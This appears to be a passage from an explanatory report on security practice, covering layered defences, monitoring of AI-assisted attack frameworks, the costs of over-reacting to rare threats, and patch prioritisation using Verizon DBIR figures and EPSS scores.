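Defence in layers means using several barriers so that an attacker has to get through all of them. A common-cause failure, such as the theft of a password that opens every barrier, can disable them together, so layers work best when they fail for different reasons. A virtual machine can limit the damage from a flaw in the container software, but it doesn't protect against a stolen API key. A spending limit can reduce the charges from the stolen key.

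Layered defenses also reduce the need to estimate each risk exactly. Dontje recommends them because defenders cannot prepare for every threat. An operator with a second barrier can be wrong about the first without immediately losing its data.

A barrier that fails may still slow an intruder long enough for someone to notice. Monitoring is especially useful against the AI frameworks the NCSC described, since they search exhaustively and are easy to detect. The agency warned that future versions may be stealthier, so this advantage may not last.

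### The costs of too much doubt

Acting on every doubt is expensive and slow. Confidential mode would add about a week to a training run like Llama 3's, and a developer that owns its building and trusts its administrators might gain little from it. A hasty response to one attack can also weaken defenses against another. For example, an operator who turned off the IOMMU to stop a timing leak would make some Rowhammer attacks easier.

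The most common harm from acting on doubt is probably neglect of ordinary patching. Verizon, the US telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of security incidents. Its 2026 edition found that 31% of incidents began with an exploited software flaw and 13% with stolen or misused credentials, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported.

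Organisations were slow to fix even the flaws that attackers were known to use. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. If staff spend those weeks preparing for an interposer attack instead of patching, they leave open flaws that criminals already exploit.

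There are too many published flaws to treat each one as an emergency. Before June 2026, Microsoft issued about 100 advisories a month. A team that could review only that many would need 14 months to get through October's 1,415. Operators therefore have to choose which flaws to patch first, and EPSS scores can help, even though they have a poor record of rating exploited flaws highly in advance. Cyentia found that patching every flaw with a score of at least 10% would cover 80% of exploitation, and that attackers used about half of the flaws this would patch.

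Cyentia's result differs from the one in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* partly because the two studies used different thresholds, and a flaw can score above 10% without reaching 50%. They also used different records of exploitation. An operator can reasonably use the scores to decide what to patch first, but a low score is not a good reason to leave an internet-facing server unpatched.
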